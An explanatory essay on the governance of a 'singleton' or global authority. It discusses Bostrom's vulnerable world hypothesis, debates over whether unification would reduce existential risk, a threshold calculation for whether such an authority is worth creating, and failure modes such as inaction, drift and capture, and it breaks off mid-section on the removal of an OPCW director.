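# Governing a singleton: keeping a powerful global authority to its stated purpose

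## What a singleton is and why anyone would want one

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he writes that the agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

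This is a demanding definition. A government of the whole Earth would not meet it if there were independent space colonies within reach. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which Bostrom calls the most ambitious attempts so far to create even a limited world government, never came close to having either power.

### Kinds of singleton

The definition doesn't specify what the agency consists of or how it makes decisions. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. It could also be a human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced to the same level.

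Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. All advanced cultures might come to hold basically the same values, and those cultures together with their shared values would then count as the "agency". Or a moral code might spread until it covered everyone. Suppose the code tells its followers to favor other followers. Once enough people follow it and can detect and punish those who don't, outsiders do better by joining, and the rest of the world adopts the code out of self-interest. If the code prescribes enough to steer world society toward common goals, the result is a singleton. Pablo, in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a looser test, which is that humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

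World government is therefore one kind of singleton, and the one with a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it as the union of all humankind under one common political authority, and traces the idea back to ancient thought. Dante argued in the fourteenth century that when two rulers of equal rank quarrel, someone with wider jurisdiction must judge between them, and that only a universal monarch could be the final judge. In 1946, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Einstein wanted a world government with a clear-cut constitution and sole control of offensive weapons. Kant had already made the two classic objections in the eighteenth century, that a single world power would become a despotism and that its laws would lose force as its range increased. The fear of tyranny has persisted, although Koenig-Archibugi argues in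 *The controversial case for a world government* that a world government need not be tyrannical.

A governmental singleton acts through a global authority, an institution with organs and staff. People could design one by treaty and constitution, which they could hardly do with a worldwide convergence of values. A singleton need not make the world uniform. It could contain a great many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its aims. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, inefficiency and a tendency to expand their own powers. He is right about singletons in general, but his point is less reassuring about a global authority, because it would very probably be a large human bureaucracy.

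### The problems it would solve

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. In a coordination problem in this sense, each party does what is sensible for itself, and all of them end up with a result they would have preferred to avoid. The standard example is an arms race between two states. Neither dares to stop alone, though both would be richer and safer if both stopped. Bostrom lists four such problems that may matter for humanity's long-term future.

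- Arms races in weapons that could cause enormous destruction or even extinction. These are costly even when no war follows.
- A race to colonize space. Robin Hanson built a model which predicts that, without a singleton, competing colonists would burn up the resources of the cosmos that all of them might have shared.
- Extreme inequality, where one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. The winner might well form a singleton of its own. A singleton that people had created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equitably.
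- Evolution in a bad direction. Selection has no built-in tendency to favor what people value, and a singleton could deliberately change which traits lead to success.

The first danger he lists is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, and no outside competitor remains to overtake it or show its people something better. The drawbacks of added layers of bureaucracy might also outweigh the benefits of coordination. Trying to create a singleton by force, against rivals with real power, could be disastrous. And with good enough surveillance and security technology, a singleton might last forever, which could be its best or worst feature depending on the singleton.

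Bostrom nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to international bodies. Extrapolating from this trend gives only weak evidence, but if he is even possibly right, then even people who would much rather never see a singleton should care about how to keep one to a decent purpose.

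### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The reasons so far don't make a singleton urgent, but an argument in Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* might. He pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention, and it can't be put back once drawn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and many have been some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, since no one was being especially careful.

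His main example is a world in which atomic bombs are easy to make. Real ones need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a great deal of money and skill. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, scientists could have tried to keep the secret, but others would have discovered it themselves, and a ban on research would have made clever people wonder what the ban was for. Governments could have confiscated batteries and glass, but never all of them. Of the millions of people able to destroy a city, a few hundred would have done it out of hatred or delusion, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

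The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

By devastation he means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting more than a decade. The two World Wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. The threshold is well below existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He set it there because he wanted to know what would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thinks something short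 of extinction would. An authority whose stated purpose is to prevent all devastation needs a wider reach than one meant to prevent only existential catastrophes, because far more events could kill 15 percent of humanity than could end it.

The semi-anarchic default condition is, more or less, the present state of the world. It has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups within their territory from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
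2. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have the usual wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

A black ball could do its damage in several ways. In "easy nukes", destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about. In "safe first strike", only powerful states can do the damage, but whoever attacks first escapes nearly unharmed, so mutual fear pushes ordinary governments toward war. In "worse global warming", billions of people each gain a little from an act that does little harm alone but is ruinous in combination. Bostrom adds a case of bad luck, "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment that everyone thought safe destroys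 the planet. Coordination would not have prevented this, because by his definition the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated. A singleton could make the same mistake.

It would be hard to avoid these dangers without new powers of government. A general halt to technological development would require something close to an end of inventive activity everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He does favor holding back particular lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. Making people less destructive might not help much either, because some technologies would need only one person willing to use them. Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if it ruined them too, might reduce the danger from them by 5 or 10 percent, because nobody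 knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a given technology.

That leaves two gaps in how the world is governed. States lack the capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping any individual or small group, extremely reliably, from carrying out a highly illegal act, even when no punishment would deter them. The world also lacks the capacity for global governance, which means solving the gravest common problems and securing cooperation even when a state has strong incentives to cheat or refuse to sign. Some dangers would require both capacities. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would leave everyone else exposed, and someone would have to compel that country to monitor them.

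Bostrom describes what thorough policing might look like in a "High-tech Panopticon", where everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and audio to software that interprets it in real time. When the software flags something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

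Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance system of this kind once a black ball was in view. Building it would take many years, and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. Even after decades of living with the threat of nuclear war, states had achieved only limited disarmament. One could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that whoever later gained control of it would have a ready-made tool of oppression.

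All this is a pro tanto reason for the world to acquire these capacities, which means that other reasons may outweigh it. Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether the world should do so. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance because he considers them already well known. His argument supports the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization, but not a general power to make states cooperate on other matters.

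The argument does not strictly require a singleton either, since a world could acquire both capacities and still leave a good deal of power elsewhere. But an institution that can compel every state on the questions states care about most already holds much of the control that defines a singleton. Its protection would also be unreliable if some state or faction could defy or overthrow it, which is a reason to make it supreme. The argument does not depend on where the power comes from. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower that could impose a solution in an emergency would, in theory, be satisfactory as far as the hypothesis goes.

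### Principals and agents

A driver takes a car with squealing brakes to a garage, and the mechanic says the discs need replacing. The driver wants a safe car at a fair price but cannot tell a worn disc from a sound one. The mechanic may want the same thing, but earns more from the bigger job. Economists call the driver the principal, the party that delegates a task, and the mechanic the agent, the party that carries it out and may have other aims. The arrangement goes wrong when those aims differ and the principal cannot easily check the work.

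People who hire a mechanic can protect themselves by asking to see the old part, getting a second opinion, complaining to a regulator or taking the car elsewhere next time. When humanity is the principal and a global authority is the agent, their aims can differ in the same way, but the work is much harder to inspect because success consists of catastrophes that never happen. Humanity also has no other authority to switch to. The authority's founders face the same problem at every level of the organization, since each official is the agent of someone higher up.

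Bostrom mentions the difficulty in passing. He observes that the people who allocate science funding may care more about satisfying intellectual curiosity, and less about keeping risks low, than the public that provides the money. He also grants that a global institution, further from ordinary people than any national government, may be more prone to "bureaucratic sclerosis or political drift away from the public interest". His case for such an institution rests on what it could prevent and doesn't settle what its officials would try to do. What would have to be true of a global authority, and what would its founders have to build into it, for it to keep to its purpose?

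## Test the argument: could it act, and would it?

The case for a global authority that prevents catastrophes has four steps. Most of the material for them comes from Bostrom's paper, though he doesn't list them in this form or endorse the last one outright.

1. Civilization is in danger because nobody can reliably stop individuals from misusing certain technologies, or make states cooperate over them.
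2. A global authority with enough power could do both.
3. It would therefore do both.
4. Creating it would therefore lower the risk of catastrophe.

The first step has exceptions. Bostrom says a vulnerability can also close when people find an affordable way to protect themselves, so a cheap vaccine might deal with a dangerous virus before any world police could. States also sometimes cooperate without anyone to compel them. His example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. But it would be rash to count on a vaccine or a treaty arriving in time. The second step is hard to deny, because an authority that couldn't do these things wouldn't have enough power.

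The trouble starts when the argument moves from "could" to "would". "Could" refers to the authority's capacity, or what it would succeed in doing if it tried, while "would" refers to its disposition, or what it would try to do given who runs it, what they stand to gain and what they know.

Suppose the authority can inspect any laboratory in the world within a day, and close it. An inspector reports that a laboratory in a large member state is making a flu virus more contagious. The scientists reply that they are working on a vaccine. The head of inspections can't tell who is right. She knows that this state pays a fifth of her budget, and she remembers what happened to her predecessor after he closed a laboratory that turned out to be harmless. Although the authority has the power to close the laboratory, she asks for a second report.

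So the argument is missing the premise that the people in charge would have the motives and knowledge to use their powers for the stated purpose when it mattered, and that their staff would carry out the orders. The fourth step needs a separate premise, because an authority that did everything its founders hoped could still add more danger than it removed.

### What governments do with the power they have

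Critics of Bostrom argue that he confuses a government that can reduce the risk of catastrophe with one that will. Their evidence comes from national politics. A state that wants to stop its farmers from draining an aquifer doesn't need anybody's permission. It has a parliament, a tax office and a police force, and much of the damage happens at home. Yet almost every country pays farm subsidies, many of which encourage this sort of damage, although economists have criticized them for generations. Many countries also subsidize fossil fuels, and most have no national tax on carbon.

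The absence of carbon taxes is the weakest part of this evidence. A country that taxes carbon bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so its reluctance may be a coordination failure that a global authority would fix. Fuel subsidies are stronger evidence. A lack of coordination explains why a government does too little about a harm that falls mostly on foreigners, but not why it would spend its own money making that harm worse.

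The standard explanation is that the people who gain from a bad policy are few and pay close attention to it, while those who lose are many and hardly notice. Suppose a subsidy of $1 billion a year is split equally among a thousand producers. Each gets $1 million, which is a strong reason to hire a lobbyist. In a country of 50 million people, the subsidy costs each person $20. In a world of 8 billion, it costs each person about 12 cents, and it would have to grow to $160 billion to cost each person $20. On this reasoning, a world government could adopt much worse policies than a national one before the public objected. The effect may be weaker in practice, since a larger population also contains more rival groups who want the same money. Still, there is no obvious reason for the problem to disappear at a global scale.

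All this is good evidence that governments with power don't always use it well, but poor evidence of how often they fail, because the critics picked the failures. The same states also run sewers, vaccinate children and keep aircraft from colliding. Officials of a global authority would also be in as much danger from a pandemic as everyone else, which ought to give them a stronger motive to act than agriculture officials have to fix a bad farm subsidy.

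It is hard to say how much a single government would act. Fear of nuclear war led the superpowers to only limited disarmament, but Bostrom attributes this to the lack of anyone who could enforce a treaty between them. The Cold War is therefore a poor guide to what a single government would do.

### Does Bostrom make the mistake?

Some of Bostrom's sentences do invite the charge, because a reader could easily conclude from them that the problem is solved once the power exists. He discusses "safe first strike", the case in which whichever state attacks first escapes nearly unharmed. He writes that with effective global governance the solution "becomes trivial", because the governing institution simply forbids all states to use the technology destructively. It could order them to dismantle their nuclear weapons, and it could send in inspectors with whatever powers the job required. He also says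 that preventive policing and global governance together would be "sufficient to stabilize most vulnerabilities", and that research could then safely continue.

Bostrom also defines the semi-anarchic default condition largely by capacity. Two of its three features are limited capacities, and he says that a surveillance system on standby would be enough to take the world out of the condition along one dimension. A world could therefore leave the condition by acquiring powers that its rulers then failed to use. Bostrom doesn't promise that such a world would be safe, because he hypothesizes only that leaving the condition is necessary for safety and leaves open whether it is enough.

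His defenders reply that a solution can be trivial without anyone adopting it. This seems right. A parliament could abolish farm subsidies in an afternoon, for example, even if it never does. They add that "effective" may mean more than powerful, since a government that could ban a doomsday weapon but didn't would not be effective. But if an effective government is one that does what it should, it is unsurprising that effective governance solves the problem, and a founder still has to find out how to create such a government.

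Other parts of the paper support the defense better. Bostrom treats political will as separate from technical means. He expects people to demand drastic measures after a few great cities are destroyed, but warns that without such a disaster the will to act may never appear. He says that a world government could be captured by a special interest group or by followers of a pernicious ideology. In a note he allows that policing or global governance might increase the total danger, and that leaders with great powers of surveillance might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions. In another note he warns that a well-meant surveillance project might have flaws that appear only after it has run normally for a while. His remark about political drift and his refusal to give an overall verdict also count in his favor.

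Bostrom knows the difference between an authority's capacity to act and its disposition to do so, and the charge that he confuses them is unfair. But apart from sketching safeguards for the surveillance system, he gives no reason to expect that an authority would use its powers well. This does little harm to a paper that sets out to identify one consideration among many, but it is a large gap for anyone who cites the paper as a reason to build such an authority.

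### A constituency of everyone

Perhaps unification would itself make the authority more willing to act. A national government answers to its own citizens, so it has a political reason to care only about the harm a catastrophe does to them, while a world government would answer to everyone.

The philosopher Toby Ord hopes that humanity will grow out of its present danger by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that unity would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to many nations. These nations, he writes, already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so merging them into a single actor would multiply their constituencies by no more than twenty.

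His population figures are a little off. Only India and China have more than 5 percent of the world's people. The United States is third with 4.2 percent, so its factor is about 24. The factor is 100 for a country with 1 percent, but only six for China, which has about 17 percent. The correction doesn't weaken his point much, since the United States and China could probably do more about these dangers than anyone else.

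To illustrate the factor, suppose a measure would spare the world $100 billion in harm. A country with 5 percent of the world's people, expecting 5 percent of the benefit, has reason to spend up to $5 billion on it. A world government has reason to spend up to $100 billion. If the measure costs $50 billion, it is well worth it for the world, but no country of that size would pay for it alone. Thorstad grants elsewhere in the paper that safety is a global public good and that each nation would prefer to leave the work to others. Unification would remove that temptation.

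But the example assumes that a government spends in proportion to what its citizens stand to gain, and the record of farm subsidies makes this doubtful. A government that neglects its own people's interests will not necessarily do better when it has more people. The authority would have at most twenty times as much reason to act, and it might still not act.

Thorstad thinks a factor of twenty would be far too small, partly because he is asking whether existential risk could fall low enough to give humanity an immensely long future. Some philosophers argue from that prospect that reducing risk today is overwhelmingly important. His example of a pessimistic view is a risk of 20 percent per century. Even on the generous assumption that making the problem twenty times as important also makes the risk twenty times smaller, a risk of 1 percent per century would remain. Humanity could then expect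 about 99 more centuries, which is much too short to support those philosophers' argument. The founders of a global authority can aim for less. Cutting the risk from 20 percent to 1 percent would be a great success by ordinary standards, and even cutting it to 10 percent would be well worth doing.

Most of the people who would lose by human extinction have not been born, and they would have no vote under a world government, just as they have none under a national one. Thorstad therefore treats patience as a separate virtue, which a government doesn't gain by being unified. Short election cycles push politicians toward quick results. Some countries have tried citizens' assemblies that represent future generations, or commissioners who look after their interests. He accepts that such reforms have drawn more attention to the climate, but doubts that they could persuade a largely impatient population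 to make great sacrifices for people in the far future, and voters might well throw out any system that was much more patient than they were.

### Changing the situation that states are in

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, reply that Thorstad has looked at the wrong mechanism. They think unification would reduce extinction risk mainly by changing the situation in which governments act, even if leaders cared no more about extinction than they do now.

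Great powers that fear one another develop dangerous weapons hurriedly and with little care for safety. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons program that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Fear of falling behind was enough to cause this, even if leaders in Moscow cared about Soviet lives. Without a rival, most of the reason for such a program would disappear.

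This argument is better than the one about constituencies because it requires less of the people in charge, but its definition is a weak point. Jebari and Adler define a "world system of governance" as a set of global political institutions that significantly reduces the risk of war between states, establishes an authority that people regard as legitimate for settling disputes, and greatly eases international cooperation. The definition covers everything from a voluntary union of states to a world state with a monopoly on force, but it excludes any global institution that fails to keep the peace. It is therefore almost true by definition that such a system reduces the risk of extinction, and the open question is whether people could build an institution that qualifies. Jebari and Adler concede that the size of the reduction is hard to predict.

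One can get around the definition by taking the dangers one at a time. If the world united and the new authority then did nothing more, some dangers would shrink anyway, while others would hardly change until somebody made a decision, found the money and saw the work through. The table sorts the main dangers by whether unity alone would reduce them. It draws on the causes that Jebari and Adler list for each risk, though they don't separate the effects of unity from those of deliberate action.

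| Danger | What goes away with unity alone | What somebody still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | The rival states, and their reasons for attacking first | Dismantle or guard the weapons left over |
| Arms races, including races in biological weapons and AI | The fear of falling behind a rival | Stop anyone from starting again in secret |
| Severe global warming | The advantage of leaving the cost to other countries | Set limits on emissions and enforce them |
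| Pandemics | Some hoarding of vaccines, and disinformation about a rival's vaccines | Detect outbreaks, develop treatments and distribute them |
| Asteroids | The fear that a rival will turn a deflection system into a weapon | Find the asteroid and build the system |
| Dangerous research | Military rivalry as a motive for it | Decide which work is too dangerous, and stop it |

The structural argument is strongest for war and arms races. To the extent that states fight and arm because there are other states, a single government removes the cause, even if its officials are not wise or unselfish.

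Global unity could make asteroid deflection safer, but might not be enough to get a system built. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids because he thinks people are more likely to use the technology to steer one toward the Earth than away from it. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a deflection system would increase the risk unless global institutions could create trust between nations. Under a trusted world government, the system might be worth building. But the government would have to pay for it decades or centuries before it did any good, and a politician who spent the money on something else would almost certainly get away with it.

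Pandemics are similar. During COVID-19, countries hoarded protective equipment and tests, closed borders with little benefit and withheld important data, and some spread false claims about foreign vaccines. A single government would have less reason to do some of these things, but it could still be slow to notice an outbreak, or keep quiet about one to avoid embarrassment. The world spent $2.4 trillion on its armed forces in 2023, and disarmament would free money for reducing risk, but Jebari and Adler admit there is no guarantee that a united world would spend it that way.

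The strength of the structural argument depends on which dangers are largest. According to Thorstad, people who think existential risk is very high attribute most of it to sources such as rogue artificial intelligence and sophisticated bioterrorism. Arms races increase the risk from rogue AI, so unity would help there. It would do little to stop a small group from releasing a pathogen, because such a group doesn't need a rival state as a motive. If the people Thorstad describes are right about the sources of risk, a large part of it would remain until the authority deliberately acted to reduce it.

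### Would civil war take the place of war between states?

A world with one government can still have a civil war, though not a war between independent governments. The American states had a common government, and eleven of them fought it from 1861 to 1865. A world state would rule a more varied population than any country ever has, including many people who had never wanted to join.

Some international relations theorists still expect a united world to be stable. Alexander Wendt, whom Jebari and Adler discuss, argues that people and groups struggle for recognition as equals and will sometimes risk their lives for it. Only a world state could guarantee everyone that recognition, so in his view every other arrangement must eventually break down, though he allows for setbacks and breakups along the way. His argument applies only to a state that treats everyone as an equal, and an authority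 with a disposition problem might not. Other theorists put their hopes in democracy because democracies seldom fight one another. But that pattern concerns wars between states, and a country that holds elections can still have a civil war, as the United States did.

A civil war need not be as dangerous as a war between great powers. Jebari and Adler think that insurgencies and small conflicts are unlikely to threaten human extinction. They doubt that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, fought with the two countries' current arsenals, would cause a nuclear winter severe enough to do so. To threaten extinction, a civil war would have to do as much damage as a war between great powers, and whether it could do that much would depend mostly on what had happened to the weapons.

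If the member states kept their own nuclear forces, a large member that tried to leave would create much the same crisis as two great powers do today. Bostrom mentions that the global institution could instead keep its own nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from breaking out of the ban. Whoever seized the world's only arsenal would then have no one to fear. He notes that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters had all three briefcases that went with command of the Soviet nuclear forces. If all nuclear weapons were dismantled, a civil war would begin with ordinary weapons, but a long one would give both sides the time and motive to make new nuclear weapons, since they would still know how.

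Unity would probably still reduce the danger of an enormous war, because a rebellion would have to come first, whereas great powers today already have missiles pointed at each other. But the danger would fall much further if somebody dealt with the arsenals. So even the danger that best fits the structural argument depends partly on what the authority chooses to do.

### How likely would it have to be to act?

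None of this gives a figure for the chance that a global authority would do its job. One can work out how high the chance would have to be. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *r* is the risk of an existential catastrophe this century if nobody creates the authority.
- *e* is the share of that risk which the authority would remove if it acted.
- *d* is the probability that it acts.
- *t* is the risk that the authority itself adds, in percentage points.

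The last quantity covers a lasting totalitarian regime, for which there are only rough guesses. It also covers the harm done by an authority that stayed loyal to its purpose and crushed dissent to stay in power.

With the authority in place, the total risk is *r* × (1 − *e* × *d*) + *t*. This is lower than *r* only when *r* × *e* × *d* is greater than *t*, or in other words when

*d* > *t* / (*r* × *e*).

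Thorstad's pessimistic figure for *r* is 20 percent. If, for illustration, the authority would remove 80 percent of this risk by acting, and would add 5 percentage points of its own whether or not it acted, then *d* must exceed 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.80), or about 31 percent, for the authority to reduce total risk. The total would fall from 20 percent to 9 percent if the authority were certain to act and to 17 percent if it had an even chance of acting, but would rise to 25 percent if it never acted.

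The threshold moves a great deal when the other figures change:

| Risk without the authority (*r*) | Share it could remove (*e*) | Risk it adds (*t*) | Chance of acting must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 80% | 1% | 6% |
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 63% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 63% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | no chance is high enough |

In the last row, even a perfectly reliable authority would do more harm than good, because it would remove 4 points of risk and add 5. Two people could therefore agree on everything about the authority and its officials and still disagree about whether to create it, because one thinks the world is safer than the other does.

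The structural argument lowers the threshold for *d*, because unity would remove some of the risk whether or not the authority acted. Suppose that unity alone removed 10 percent of the original risk and that deliberate action could remove a further 70 percent. With *r* at 20 percent and *t* at 5 percent, the threshold falls from 31 to about 21 percent. At these values, if unity alone removed more than a quarter of the original risk, the authority would be worth having even if its officials never acted. The danger of civil war raises the threshold, because it adds to *t*.

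Using a single number for the chance of acting is a simplification. An authority might be diligent about asteroids, where no one lobbies against action, and very bad at closing a laboratory in a powerful member state. In the calculation, *d* has to be an average across dangers, with more weight on the larger ones, so a good record on small problems would be weak evidence of its value.

The figure for added risk is just as uncertain, and it could conceivably be negative. Bostrom points out that a careful surveillance project, begun in a calm period, might forestall a more reckless one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. That could reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. The project's risk should be compared with the risk of tyranny without it, which may not be zero.

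So far the calculation covers one century. Thorstad starts from a simple model, taken from Ord, in which the risk *r* stays the same from one century to the next. Humanity can then expect (1 − *r*) / *r* further centuries, which comes to four at a risk of 20 percent. With the illustrative authority in place, the figure is about ten if the authority is certain to act, just under five if it has an even chance of acting, and three if it has no chance of acting. These figures depend on the strong assumption that the authority stays as reliable as it was at the start for as long as humanity lasts.

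The four quantities are also connected, because the powers that let an authority remove more risk tend to make it more dangerous. Compare the authority in the example with a weaker one that has less surveillance and no arsenal. The weaker one could remove only 50 percent of the original risk, but it would add only 2 percentage points of new risk. It breaks even at a 20 percent chance of acting, while the stronger one needs a 31 percent chance. If both are certain to act, the stronger one is better, with a total risk of 9 percent against 12. The two are equal when the chance of acting is one half, so founders who think their officials are less likely than that to act should choose the weaker one.

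## List the ways it could leave its purpose

So far the calculation has treated the authority as something that either acts or doesn't. It could go wrong in more ways than that, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another. Take the laboratory that is making a flu virus more contagious. The authority could fail over it in five ways:

- Inaction is failure to use a power when the mandate calls for it, the mandate being the authority's written purpose and the powers that go with it. The inspectors know that the laboratory is dangerous, and nobody closes it.
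- Drift is the gradual replacement of the stated purpose by the organization's own aims or routines. Managers reward inspectors for the number of visits they make, so the inspectors visit harmless laboratories near the airport.
- Capture is control of the authority's decisions by a narrower interest, such as a state, an industry or a faction. The state that hosts the laboratory keeps it open and gets a foreign competitor's closed.
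- Overreach is serious harm done in sincere pursuit of the mandate. The head of inspections closes every virology laboratory in the world, including the ones that make vaccines, and jails the scientists who object.
- Usurpation is seizure of the authority's powers by people who then discard its limits. The head of inspections uses her inspectors and their files to arrest her opponents, and stays on when her term ends.

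| Failure | Who causes it | How it would show early | What kind of safeguard addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Leaders who fear blame or a powerful member state | Known dangers wait for one more report | Duties and deadlines in the mandate, and outsiders who check them |
| Drift | Staff, usually without meaning to | Managers count visits instead of dangers removed, and exceptions become routine | Outside review, and a way to correct the organization |
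| Capture | Anyone with money, votes or jobs to offer | Decisions follow one party's interests, and officials who cross it lose their posts | Division of power, including power over budgets and appointments |
| Overreach | Sincere leaders with broad powers | The definition of a threat widens, and officials treat critics as dangers | A narrow mandate, and a court to enforce it |
| Usurpation | Whoever commands the police, weapons or surveillance | Leaders extend their terms, renew emergency powers and promote people for loyalty | Limits that cost those in power more to break than to keep |

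### Inaction

An international organization can keep operating for years while achieving very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organizations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organization as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicts from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar facts. A "zombie" still met, but its members traded less than the model predicts. A dead organization had stopped operating. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent zombies and 10 percent dead.

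These shares are rough, because trade may fall short after a war that no secretariat could have stopped, and countries that would have traded heavily anyway can make a useless organization look healthy. A trade secretariat also can't force anyone to trade, so its failure isn't quite inaction in the sense used here. But the study shows that organizations can keep holding meetings and paying salaries for years with little progress toward their purpose.

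Gray traces much of the difference to the staff. Organizations were more often alive when their staff could make policy without much interference from member states and when their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the extra hardship pay the US State Department gives its employees there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50 percent in Freetown, Sierra Leone. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organization, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when Guyana was fairly prosperous. The city later became poor and violent, and a report CARICOM commissioned found that the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts. Causation may partly run the other way for staff freedom, since states that want an organization to succeed have more reason to give its staff freedom. Gray tries to account for this by including how similarly the members vote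 at the United Nations, which is a reasonable but incomplete check.

Officials' principles can also keep them from acting when they should. Barnett and Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* gives the example of Yasushi Akashi. As the UN's envoy in Cambodia, he avoided using force or appearing to take sides, with some success. The UN then sent him to Yugoslavia. His critics say that he followed the same rules in Bosnia and failed to defend the safe havens there with force, when force would probably have worked. A designer who looked only for laziness and corruption would have missed this problem, since Akashi was neither lazy nor corrupt.

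In a later policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record, to tell a temporary lull from a real decline. That would help with a global authority, but a zombie organization can still meet often. A more informative measure would be how long the authority takes to reach a decision about a known danger, and whether it takes longer when the danger lies in a powerful country.

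### Drift

Barnett and Finnemore, writing in 1999, argue that international organizations go astray because of the same features that make them useful. Rules let thousands of people act predictably, but the staff may end up serving the rules. Specialists know more than generalists, but people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The article describes five ways in which this can defeat an organization's purpose:

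1. The means become the end. The UN came to treat elections as the sign that a mission had succeeded, and officials held them even when there was evidence that they were premature. In Bosnia, elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent.
2. Staff apply one remedy everywhere. In the Asian financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, much as it had in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not been spending recklessly. It later admitted that this had made matters worse.
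3. Exceptions become normal. Before 1980 the UN refugee agency insisted that refugees go home only if their return was safe and voluntary. It then began to weigh this rule against other goals, such as making peace, and one small concession followed another until refugees were going home against their will more often.
4. Staff stop hearing bad news. The anthropologist James Ferguson compared a World Bank report on Lesotho with the country itself. The report described a place that historians and geographers would hardly have recognized, but its problems were exactly the ones that the bank knew how to solve.
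5. Departments pursue different purposes. Lawyers at the refugee agency wanted to protect each refugee's rights, while its regional offices were readier to risk sending people home if that pleased member states or helped a peace agreement.

According to Barnett and Finnemore, a vague mission, weak feedback and a strong professional culture all make these problems worse. A global authority meant to prevent catastrophes could easily have all three. Feedback would be the hardest to improve, because nobody can count the catastrophes it prevented. Staff who can't measure success will be tempted to measure effort instead. They may also avoid looking too closely at their results. One scholar of peacekeeping says that after the UN's failed mission in Somalia, the organizers of its "lessons learned" conferences arranged them so that nothing embarrassing could come out.

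The evidence here consists of examples, so it can't show how common drift is. Barnett and Finnemore say that bureaucratic culture makes such behavior more likely but not certain, and they know of no study of how exceptions become normal in international organizations.

Drift can turn out well. West African states founded ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies. It achieved little in trade, but in 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war. By Gray's account, many people now regard its peacekeeping arrangements as the most effective in Africa. Still, letting officials with worldwide police powers choose a new purpose for themselves would be dangerous. If the purpose has to change, the people they answer to should change it openly.

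Gray's results suggest that staff need freedom from member states to get anything done, but Barnett and Finnemore's examples show that staff with that freedom may drift from their organization's purpose. A founder who gives staff more independence to prevent inaction may therefore increase the risk of drift.

### Capture

The best-known removal of an international chief inspector is that of José Bustani, a Brazilian who became head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. In April 2002 the member states voted him out before his fixed term ended. The Brazilian legal news site Migalhas reports that the United States had requested his removal. The stated reason was a lack of confidence in him, which Bustani called extremely vague. He claimed the members had given in to political pressure.

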